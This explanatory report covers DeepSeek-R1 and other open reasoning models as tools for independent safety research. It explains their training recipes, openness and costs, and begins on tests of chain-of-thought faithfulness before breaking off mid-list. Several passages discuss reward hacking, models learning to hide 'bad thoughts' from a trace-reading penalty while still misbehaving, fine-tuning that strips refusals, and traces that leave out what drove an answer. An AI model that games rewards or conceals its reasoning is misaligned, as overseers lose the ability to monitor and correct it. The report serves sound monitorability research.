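# DeepSeek-R1 and open reasoning models in independent safety research

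## What open reasoning models are and why outsiders could study them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it gives its final answer. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, was the first to rival the best closed systems and have parameters anyone could download. Over the next ten months, Alibaba's Qwen team, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI also published downloadable reasoning models. Developers had suggested that people could catch a model's misconduct by reading its written reasoning, which works only if that reasoning is related to how the model reaches its answers. Safety researchers outside the companies could test this on R1 and later open models, but could barely do so on closed ones.

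### How a reasoning model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, a computer picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again. Numbers called parameters, or weights, determine the function's behaviour. R1 has 671 billion of them and uses about 37 billion to compute each token.

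Developers first train a model on trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other documents. This produces a base model, which can only continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions. Further training turns it into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer supplies example responses and adjusts the weights to make similar responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely.

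For a maths problem, the scoring rule can be a program that compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it can run the model's code against tests. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These checks score only the final answer, not the text the model writes before it. If a model gets more problems right when it writes at length first, training will make it write at length. The text before the answer is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, and in R1's output a pair of markers separates it from the answer.

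*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the paper that accompanied the model, describes applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. This method, called zero-RL, produced R1-Zero. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek trained R1 through a longer sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read. Both models were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each sampled answer against others to the same question.

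DeepSeek also made six distilled models, which are smaller models fine-tuned on the outputs of a larger one. It started with models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on about 800,000 samples it had curated with R1. None of the six went through R1's reinforcement learning, but the names used in the literature can obscure this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists a competitor as "DS-R1 32B", which is a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Results from that model are about imitation of R1 and may not carry over to R1 itself.

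### Hidden traces before January 2025

OpenAI introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also explained in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), why users would not see the model's raw reasoning trace.

OpenAI reasoned that a trace could let people "read the mind" of a model and watch, for example, for signs that it was manipulating a user. This required letting the model write its reasoning freely, so OpenAI could not train the trace to comply with its content policies. The trace might therefore contain things the company did not want to show users. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Users would instead get a summary written by a model, and OpenAI trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from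 the trace in its answer.

The safety part of this argument is coherent, but OpenAI made it conditional on the trace being "faithful and legible". Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports the factors that influenced the answer, and legibility is how easily a human can follow it. Both have to be tested empirically, which requires the raw text. Outsiders had only o1's answers, its summaries and a few sample traces that OpenAI published in the announcement. Summaries are a poor substitute for the raw text because they can leave out the sentence a researcher is looking for or turn a garbled passage into clean prose.

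In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that he was "not at all happy" with OpenAI's decision to hide o1's chain of thought. He took "competitive advantage", a reason OpenAI had given, to mean that the company wanted to stop rivals from training on reasoning it had paid for. OpenAI also kept its training method secret. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that the two omissions together kept the wider research community from studying such models in any depth and left it to speculate about how OpenAI had trained o1.

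Before R1, Alibaba's Qwen team had released QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with a readable trace and public weights, in late November 2024. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, noted its permissive Apache 2.0 licence and the evident influence of o1. The team presented the model as an experiment and warned on its model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, that it might switch languages unexpectedly or reason in circles without reaching an answer. It was also much weaker than R1. DeepSeek's model card for R1 reports 2024 AIME scores of 44.0% for the preview, 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1. Before January 2025, a sceptic could therefore attribute any oddity in an open trace to the weakness of the model, but that explanation was much less convincing after R1.

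### Four kinds of openness

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "fully open-source". The company published the weights and an account of the training, and changed its terms so that anyone could train other models on R1's outputs, but it did not publish the training data. A model can be open in at least four ways, and a developer can choose some of them and not others.

Open weights let people download a model's parameters, run it on their own machines and alter it. An open trace lets users see the model's reasoning text. Google's Gemini 2.5 for a time had an open trace but closed weights, as Marjanović and colleagues point out. An open recipe is a description of the training detailed enough for others to attempt something similar. The rarest kind of openness is releasing the data and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In this report, "open-weight"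 describes a model with downloadable weights, and "fully open" describes an open-weight model whose data, code and checkpoints are also public.

| Release | Date | Licence | Trace | Recipe | Data and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (closed weights) | 12 Sept 2024 | none | summary only | closed | closed |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Nov 2024 | Apache 2.0 | open | not described on its card | closed |
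| R1-Zero and R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | MIT | open | detailed | data closed; base model public |
| Six R1 distilled models | 20 Jan 2025 | MIT, on Qwen and Llama bases | open | described | data closed; starting models public |
| QwQ-32B | 6 March 2025 | Apache 2.0 | open | brief outline | data closed; base model public |
| Qwen3 (eight models) | 29 April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | open | four-stage outline | data closed; some base models public |
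| gpt-oss (two models) | 5 Aug 2025 | Apache 2.0 | open | brief outline | closed |
| Olmo 3 | 20 Nov 2025 | Apache 2.0 | open | full, with code | open |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both permit modification and commercial use. DeepSeek released all six distilled models under the MIT licence but noted that the two based on Llama derive from models under Meta's own licences.

The finished QwQ-32B followed R1 by about six weeks. Alibaba (2025) said it was made by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, with rewards from automatic checkers and a general reward model (a second network trained to score responses), but gave few other details. The Qwen3 series, which Alibaba (2025) announced in April, can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights, so anyone can test what the trace adds while holding the model fixed. In July the team went back to separate thinking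 and non-thinking versions for the largest model, according to Qwen's changelog, so researchers reporting on "Qwen3-235B" need to specify which release they used.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI released them under the Apache 2.0 license with a usage policy, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company disclosed little about how it trained them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions a mostly English dataset weighted towards science and code, as well as a fine-tuning stage and a "high-compute" reinforcement learning stage, similar to those used for its closed o4-mini. According to the headline of Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025), OpenAI was keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret.

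OpenAI disclosed that it had put no direct supervision on the trace of either gpt-oss model, and said it hoped outsiders would use the models to build and test their own monitors. The lack of supervision matters for safety work because it bears on monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect the behaviour of interest. OpenAI gave an example of how far an unsupervised trace can differ from the answer. Told never to say the word "5" in any form, gpt-oss-120b wrote "5" and "five" freely in its trace while it worked out how to keep them out of its reply. DeepSeek, by contrast, had rewarded R1 for keeping its trace in one language and had scored the trace for harmful content, so the two companies' traces are not the same kind of evidence, even though both are open.

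Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) announced the release of training data, code, weights and checkpoints from each major stage, and of an improved version, Olmo 3.1, on 12 December. According to Particle.news' *Allen Institute for AI Releases Olmo 3 With Full Model-Flow Transparency*, the weights are under an Apache 2.0 licence. The largest models have 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues measured Olmo 3.1 Think at 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, about level with Qwen3-32B at 80.8%, so choosing a fully open model of this size no longer meant accepting much weaker performance on competition maths. Olmo 3.1 Think still scored well below Qwen3-32B on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with 57.5% against 67.3%.

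### The Nature paper

DeepSeek disclosed more about how it made R1 in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that, in response to referees' comments, the team toned down language that likened the model to a person, clarified technical details such as the kinds of data it had used, and added material on safety. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Gibney that without a norm of sharing this much, outsiders would find it very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks.

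DeepSeek's paper also acknowledges R1's limits. Nature Asia's summary lists occasional language mixing, sensitivity to prompt wording, and little improvement so far on software engineering tasks. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand", but he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

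Peer review did not lead DeepSeek to release its training data. The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives the learning rate, the number of answers sampled per question (16), the number of training steps for R1-Zero (10,400), and the size of the dataset that taught a reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones (106,000 prompts). A reader who wants to repeat the run still has to find other questions to train on. The OSAI Index, which rates AI releases for openness, similarly found that R1's original paper described the techniques but not the training data. The base model has the same problem. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored the company zero on disclosing how it crawls the web, and noted that a public question about the crawler's name had gone unanswered.

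### Which experiments each kind of access permits

Reading traces requires the least of researchers, who don't need to run the model themselves because DeepSeek sold access to R1 over the internet at $2.19 per million output tokens. Marjanović and colleagues worked largely in this way. They found that R1's traces follow a regular pattern in which the model restates the problem, breaks it down, reaches an interim answer, and then reconsiders the problem several times, often returning to formulations it has already tried. They also found that, for each maths problem, accuracy is highest within a certain range of trace lengths and falls when traces are longer. Qwen3's traces resembled R1's, while gpt-oss's were structured very differently, but all three models had this best range of lengths.

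Reading traces alone can't show whether a long trace makes the model go wrong or whether a model that has already gone wrong keeps writing. To tell these apart, a researcher has to alter the trace.

Open weights make it easy to edit a model's reasoning partway through, because the model generates one token at a time and computes each from all the text before it. A researcher can stop R1 after 200 tokens, delete a sentence or change a 7 to an 8, and have it continue from the altered text. R1 sometimes skips its reasoning and leaves the trace empty, so DeepSeek advises users to force every response to begin with the marker that opens the trace. Researchers can use the same method to insert a false step or a whole trace from another model.

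Access to the weights also lets researchers study the model's internal activity. For each token, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, in each of its layers (gpt-oss-120b has 36). Researchers can record these and train a small classifier on them to test, for instance, whether the final answer is detectable before the trace states it. They can also change the activations and see how the text changes. Ordinary paid access to a closed model provides little beyond the text. R1 needs a server with several high-end graphics processors, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smallest distilled model has only 1.5 billion parameters. These differences in size give researchers a strong reason to experiment on distilled models, which repeatedly raises the question of whether those models behave like R1.

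Retraining requires the weights and a licence that allows changes. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, using biology and cybersecurity material to produce versions that would not refuse requests, and concluded that even these did not reach the "high" capability level in its risk framework. Outsiders can run similar tests without asking permission. They can also train a model to hide something and check whether its reasoning trace reveals it. If the training recipe is also public, they can apply it to a different starting model. Tunstall told Gibney that researchers were already using R1's methods on existing models and in fields beyond maths and code.

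Researchers can compare checkpoints to see when in training a behaviour appears. DeepSeek released the base model, R1-Zero and R1, which allows a coarse comparison. It also names three intermediate versions, Dev1 to Dev3, in its paper, but the model card has no downloads for them. Qwen released base versions of some Qwen3 models but, as Ettinger and colleagues note, not of the 32-billion-parameter one. Ai2 released checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3 and a set of 7-billion-parameter zero-RL models.

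Without the training data, even comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning can mislead. If the model checks its own work more often afterward, the training may have created the habit, or it may have brought out something the base model had learned from examples of reasoning in its original training text. Ai2 deliberately put such examples into the later part of Olmo 3's base training, and anyone can look them up. For most other open-weight models, outsiders have to guess whether the training text included them. Ettinger and colleagues cite a worse case, in which test questions had leaked into a base model's training data, and reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards then raised scores about as much as training with correct ones. They therefore removed overlapping material from the data for their own zero-RL models. Repeating the whole process is still expensive, so most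 outside groups will start from a published checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million at market prices.

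## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained and what shaped its reasoning traces

How much a reader can learn from a reasoning trace depends partly on how the developer trained the model to write it. If the developer rewards only correct answers, the model can write whatever helps it reach them. If the developer also rewards tidy or harmless traces, or fine-tunes the model on traces that people have rewritten, the traces may reflect those preferences as well as the model's route to the answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero almost entirely on whether its answers were correct. Several other parts of R1's training shaped its traces, and DeepSeek has described most of them.

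### R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For reinforcement learning, it collected questions whose answers a program could check. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, these included 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify.

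DeepSeek used a short template in each prompt to instruct R1-Zero to reason before answering and to put each part between a pair of markers. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores. The accuracy score came from an automatic check of the final answer or code, and the format score depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the markers. Neither score depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these questions because it had observed that models learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes during long training runs, a problem known as reward hacking.

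At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Its final score on the 2024 AIME was 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several sampled answers. DeepSeek writes that the responses grew longer solely through "intrinsic adaptation". That is hard to reconcile with the same paper's report that accuracy and length both jumped because DeepSeek doubled the cap on response length, from 32,768 tokens, at step 8,200 of 10,400. Part of the growth in length therefore reflects a setting that DeepSeek changed, although this doesn't explain the steady growth before the change. The "aha moment", a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait", came at about the same time as the cap change.

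R1-Zero is the best public example of a strong model whose reasoning traces nobody edited or graded for content, but the traces still reflect patterns in the text its base model was trained on. That text came from web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add synthetic text on purpose, but it concludes that the base model had been trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces and could already produce plausible attempts at solutions. Reinforcement learning then made the successful kinds of attempt more common.

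### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

For each question, the model writes a group of G responses, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then computes a number called the advantage for each response i:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The training step raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

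Suppose 4 of R1-Zero's 16 responses to a maths problem are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If all 16 responses use the markers correctly, the format score adds the same amount to every reward, so the advantages don't change.

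If only one response in 16 is right, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from. Developers therefore choose questions the model sometimes solves. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes keeping only maths problems on which a strong model's pass rate was above zero and below 0.9. For Olmo 3, Ai2 discarded questions that the model already answered correctly too often, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental impact of developing the models.

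Each response receives a single advantage, which applies to both the trace and the answer. The accuracy check covers only the answer, but the update changes the probability of the whole response, which can run to thousands of tokens. If a trace contains a mistaken step or an irrelevant aside but still ends in the right answer, training reinforces the mistake or aside along with everything else. Rewarding only answers gives the model no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning, but also no incentive to report it completely.

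GRPO also restrains each update. It penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and it uses clipping to limit the influence of text whose probability has already changed a lot since the model generated it. DeepSeek kept the drift penalty weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could end up far from its starting model.

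MiniMax found that clipping affected revision markers, words such as "wait" that signal a model is reconsidering a step. Its base model rarely produced "However", "Recheck", "Wait" or "Aha". When one of these words appeared in a successful response, the first update changed its probability so much that clipping excluded it from later updates. MiniMax designed an algorithm called CISPO so that such words would keep contributing to training. DeepSeek set a very loose clipping limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning and warned that a tighter one would cut off the learning signal for many tokens. An optimiser setting can therefore affect how often a model writes "wait", even when no reward or penalty targets the word.

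GRPO was probably not essential to the result. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict the reward from a partial response. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially difficult for reasoning models because they often contradict what they wrote earlier. In its comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO's clearest advantage was that it didn't need the extra network. DeepSeek also notes that PPO's usual drift penalty can discourage long responses, though GRPO has its own length bias, which the section on self-correction explains.

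### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages and reported the model's scores after each. The table also includes R1-Zero for comparison. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares responses to everyday requests, so the test measures something closer to user appeal than to reasoning.

| Model | Starting weights | Training | Direct pressure on the trace | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
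| R1-Zero | V3-Base | reinforcement learning, 10,400 steps | placement between markers | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | fine-tuning on thousands of examples | imitation of rewritten traces | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | reinforcement learning on checkable questions | language reward | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | imitation of filtered and synthetic traces | 78.1% | 62.1% |
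| R1 | Dev3 | reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps | markers, language reward, safety reward | 79.8% | 87.6% |

DeepSeek began with cold-start data, a small set of examples that gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. It sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then gave these to a language model as examples for rewriting more traces, and people checked the results. It also had DeepSeek-V3, the assistant version of the base model, translate mixed-language traces into the language of the question and write a clean solution to follow each trace. This stage shaped the traces directly, because Dev1 learned to reproduce the edited text word by word.

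DeepSeek describes its motivation for making the reasoning read like a person's own thoughts as "primarily product-driven", because users find such responses more engaging. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It adds that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not show that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence.

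When R1 writes "Hmm, let me double-check that", the "Hmm" is poor evidence of anything like hesitation, because DeepSeek selected and edited training examples to sound that way. The check that follows may still affect the answer. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment and can't be judged from the tone of the sentence.

In the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used much the same method as for R1-Zero and added a reward applied directly to the trace, but only for keeping it in the intended language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly reduced performance but kept it because people prefer readable text. The round raised AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0% but barely changed the AlpacaEval 2.0 score.

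For the second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek used the checkpoint from the first round of reinforcement learning to generate several responses to each reasoning question. It kept only the correct responses and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. A simple program could not check the answers to some questions, so DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge those responses against a reference. DeepSeek prompted the judge to assess whether the response agreed with the reference in its "reasoning process" as well as its conclusion. DeepSeek describes the judge's input only as "model predictions", so it is unclear whether the judge read the trace.

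Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks unrelated to formal reasoning. For some of these, DeepSeek prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a trace before the answer, following a style guide that required short paragraphs and a conversational tone. The trace had to begin by working out who the user is, their situation and what they need, including unstated needs. For simple messages such as "hello", DeepSeek supplied no trace.

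DeepSeek calls these "artificial reasoning traces" and reports that they made R1 better at interpreting requests. Some of R1's speculation about the user's hidden intentions will be the opening that DeepSeek asked for, so a researcher might mistake it for a sign that R1 is thinking strategically about its audience.

According to its notes on training settings, DeepSeek started both rounds of fine-tuning from V3-Base, so Dev3 did not inherit Dev2's weights. R1 doesn't descend from R1-Zero's weights either. These earlier models shaped R1 through text that they had written and DeepSeek had selected or edited. R1 then went through 1,700 further steps of reinforcement learning. Describing its habits as products of reinforcement learning is therefore a simplification, because it acquired many of them through imitation.

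The six distilled models learned from the same examples as Dev3, so they are closer to small versions of Dev3 than of R1. The language reward influenced them only through the text they imitated, and the safety reward did not influence them at all.

### Which rewards depended on the trace

The last round of reinforcement learning combined all the earlier rewards with two reward models for general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 had compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. During R1's training, the helpfulness model received only the final summary, the part of the response after the trace. DeepSeek says it did this to minimise interference with the underlying reasoning.

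DeepSeek gave the safety model the entire response, including the trace, to catch risky, biased or harmful content wherever it appeared. This is the paper's most important disclosure for anyone who wants to use R1's traces to detect misconduct. A safety model that reads the trace can penalize a response for its reasoning even if the final answer is harmless. R1 could avoid the penalty and earn the same reward either by reasoning differently or by leaving out the objectionable sentence and doing the same thing anyway.

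Some evidence suggests the effect was modest. DeepSeek used the general requests and the two reward models only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking. In one run DeepSeek documents, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. The general data also contained about 12,000 safety questions, compared with 66,000 on helpfulness. Comparing traces from Dev3 and R1 on the same harmful requests would be the most direct test, but DeepSeek has not released Dev3.

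Keeping the trace away from the helpfulness model was valuable because it removed the incentive to make the trace itself look good, but helpfulness scores could still affect the trace indirectly. The same weights produce the trace and the summary, and the GRPO update applies to both. If a certain style of reasoning tends to come before summaries that the helpfulness model scores highly, training will make that style more common. AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in this last round, while AIME accuracy moved by less than two points, so the round changed how R1 writes for users.

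### What other developers disclose

The Qwen team also began by fine-tuning on selected traces. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team generated candidate responses with its earlier model QwQ-32B and removed those that had wrong answers, repeated themselves substantially, mixed languages or resembled questions reserved for validation. It also removed traces that contradicted the final summary or showed clear signs of guessing.

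These last two filters matter for faithfulness. Removing contradictions should teach a model to write traces that agree with its answers, which is useful if the model changes its answer to fit the reasoning but misleading if it changes only the text. The filter on guessing removes traces that admit to a guess, even though they may accurately report how the model got its answer, and it can let through traces that present a guess as a derivation. The Qwen team deliberately kept this stage small, so the filters may have had limited influence.

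The Qwen team then used GRPO for reinforcement learning on 3,995 questions. In 170 steps, the largest model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. The team next fine-tuned the model to answer with or without a trace, and finished with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Rewards in this last stage came from fixed rules, a Qwen2.5 model that compared the response with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. The team writes that these two models scored the "response". Some outside reviewers have inferred that this included the trace, which is plausible, but the wording leaves this unclear.

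Only Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, the largest models of their respective types, went through all four stages. The other six learned from larger Qwen3 models, first by imitating their outputs and then by writing their own responses and matching the larger model's probabilities for each token. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process. A researcher who experiments on Qwen3-8B is therefore studying a distilled model, although its name doesn't indicate this.

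MiniMax started with correctness and format rewards, like DeepSeek, and gradually mixed in 25,000 general questions scored by a reward model. It found that the reward model preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Improving the reward model in advance often failed to solve the problem, so MiniMax monitored output length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the main model's outputs grew longer without getting better. Outside reviewers have read this as an admission that MiniMax trained heavily on the trace. The inference is fair, since the passage concerns reward models for long chains of thought and mentions "assessing such CoT responses". But *MiniMax-M1* doesn't state outright that the reward model received the trace, and a reward model that read only final answers could also have favoured long ones.

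MiniMax also shaped its model's traces with a rule that was not part of the reward. Some prompts sent the model into long repetitive loops, so MiniMax stopped generation whenever 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99. This rule determines which traces the model can finish and learn from, but a safety researcher would not normally look for it.

Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI put no "direct optimization pressure" on the reasoning traces of its gpt-oss models. The model card cites earlier OpenAI research showing that if training penalises "bad thoughts" in the trace, a model can learn to hide its thinking while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI also warned developers not to show users unfiltered traces. The card also says that OpenAI taught the models to refuse harmful requests through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it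 answers. A model could learn this partly from example traces, and the word "direct" may leave room for them. OpenAI's statement is therefore good evidence that no reward model graded the traces, but weaker evidence that nobody influenced what they say about safety.

Olmo 3 is easier to investigate because its training data are public. Ettinger and colleagues first fine-tuned Olmo 3 Think on synthetic examples with long traces. They then applied direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with an extended version of GRPO. This brought larger gains after the preference stage than it did directly after fine-tuning. Outsiders can search the data from all three stages for refusals, admissions of guessing or remarks about the user.

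Ai2 also used long traces to fine-tune Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant to answer without long reasoning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that this improved the model's maths and code without making its outputs longer. Both versions have therefore learned from reasoning traces, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that training.

DeepSeek states that a reward model graded R1's traces for safety, while the developers of Qwen3 and MiniMax-M1 are vague about whether theirs did. This makes R1 look worse for monitoring, but the vagueness is not evidence that the other developers trained less on the traces. Until developers say which text each reward model received, a researcher who finds that two open models differ in how much they reveal cannot confidently attribute the difference to training on the trace.

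### What the training cost

DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero and R1 together took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, which it estimates cost $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero accounts for 101,000 of those GPU-hours, or $202,000, and ran on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000.

These figures exclude salaries, annotation and the base model, which DeepSeek had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They also appear to exclude preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which used a different type of processor. For comparison, OpenAI says the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. The $294,000 is best understood as the cost of turning a strong base model into a reasoning model when the developer already knows how.

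The cost is still low for the result, which matters for independent research. A university group could not have trained V3-Base, but once DeepSeek published the base model and the method, many groups could afford to try the method on smaller models.

### Outside reproductions

Attempts to reproduce R1's training began almost immediately. Hugging Face started Open-R1 to rebuild the parts of the pipeline that DeepSeek had not released. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models, an approach known as zero-RL, and both dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DAPO also loosened the upper clipping limit. MiniMax later used DAPO's published maths questions to compare algorithms on Qwen2.5-32B, and found that CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy in half as many training steps and that both outperformed GRPO. Researchers also got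 zero-RL to work at a much smaller scale, with one recipe training a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight A100 processors.

Nearly all the early projects used Qwen2.5, so their successes might reflect the model more than the method. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions and check their own work before any reinforcement learning, which they attribute to the synthetic data in the models' original training. They ran zero-RL on ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each run used GRPO and about 8,000 school and competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

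Accuracy rose for all ten models. Averaged over six maths tests, Llama-3.1-8B went from 10.6% to 22.0%, Mistral-Small-24B from 27.6% to 49.6% and Qwen2.5-32B from 45.9% to 61.9%. This is good evidence that R1-Zero's basic result does not depend on DeepSeek's base model or on anything undisclosed in its data. But the results were far below R1-Zero's. On the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts, Qwen2.5-32B reached 27.2% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0.2%.

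Responses grew longer in nine of the ten models, but longer responses did not always contain more reasoning. Mistral-7B's responses often reached the length limit, and when Zeng and colleagues read them, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. The model's average score still rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, so it would have looked like a small version of R1-Zero to anyone who checked only accuracy and length.

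The project also tested two of DeepSeek's choices. Zeng and colleagues found that strict format rewards, such as requiring the answer in a box, held back models that were poor at following instructions, because training penalised correct answers in the wrong layout. The questions also had to be at the right difficulty for the model, as the GRPO formula would suggest, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

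In another experiment, fine-tuning on conventional example solutions before reinforcement learning improved the model quickly but limited how freely it explored afterwards, and it ended up reasoning less well than it did without them. DeepSeek's results are more favourable to fine-tuning first, since R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, but DeepSeek used long traces that already contained checking and revision. The examples a model imitates at the start can evidently limit what it later learns through reinforcement learning, even when the reward never depends on the trace.

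## Faithfulness: whether the trace reports what influenced the answer

Researchers have measured how often R1 and other open models report what influenced their answers. Most researchers add a hint to a wrong answer to a question, select the cases where the model follows the hint, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. Their figures for R1 range from 39% to 95%, and much of that range comes from differences in how they counted.

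### What faithfulness means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) definition of faithfulness as the match between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they usually check only whether the trace reports what influenced the answer. They change something in the prompt and, if the answer changes, look for a mention of that change in the trace.

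Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, legibility and monitorability. Suppose a professor's opinion in the prompt causes a model to answer a medical question incorrectly. A trace that gives a fluent medical argument without mentioning the professor is legible and plausible (convincing to a reader) but unfaithful. If the model defers to the professor in a jumble of English and Chinese, the trace is faithful but hard to read. Monitorability depends on what the reader wants to detect. If the model mentions the professor but claims to have reached the same answer independently, the trace is unfaithful but still gives a monitor a reason to look closer.

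In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) measure what they call "behavioural" faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning is consistent with how the model's answers vary across related prompts. A model could pass this kind of test and still compute its answers in a way the trace doesn't describe.

### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the hint test on twelve open-weight models. It has four steps:

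1. In the baseline run, the model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. In the hinted run, the model gets the same question plus a hint to a wrong option, which Young picked at random.
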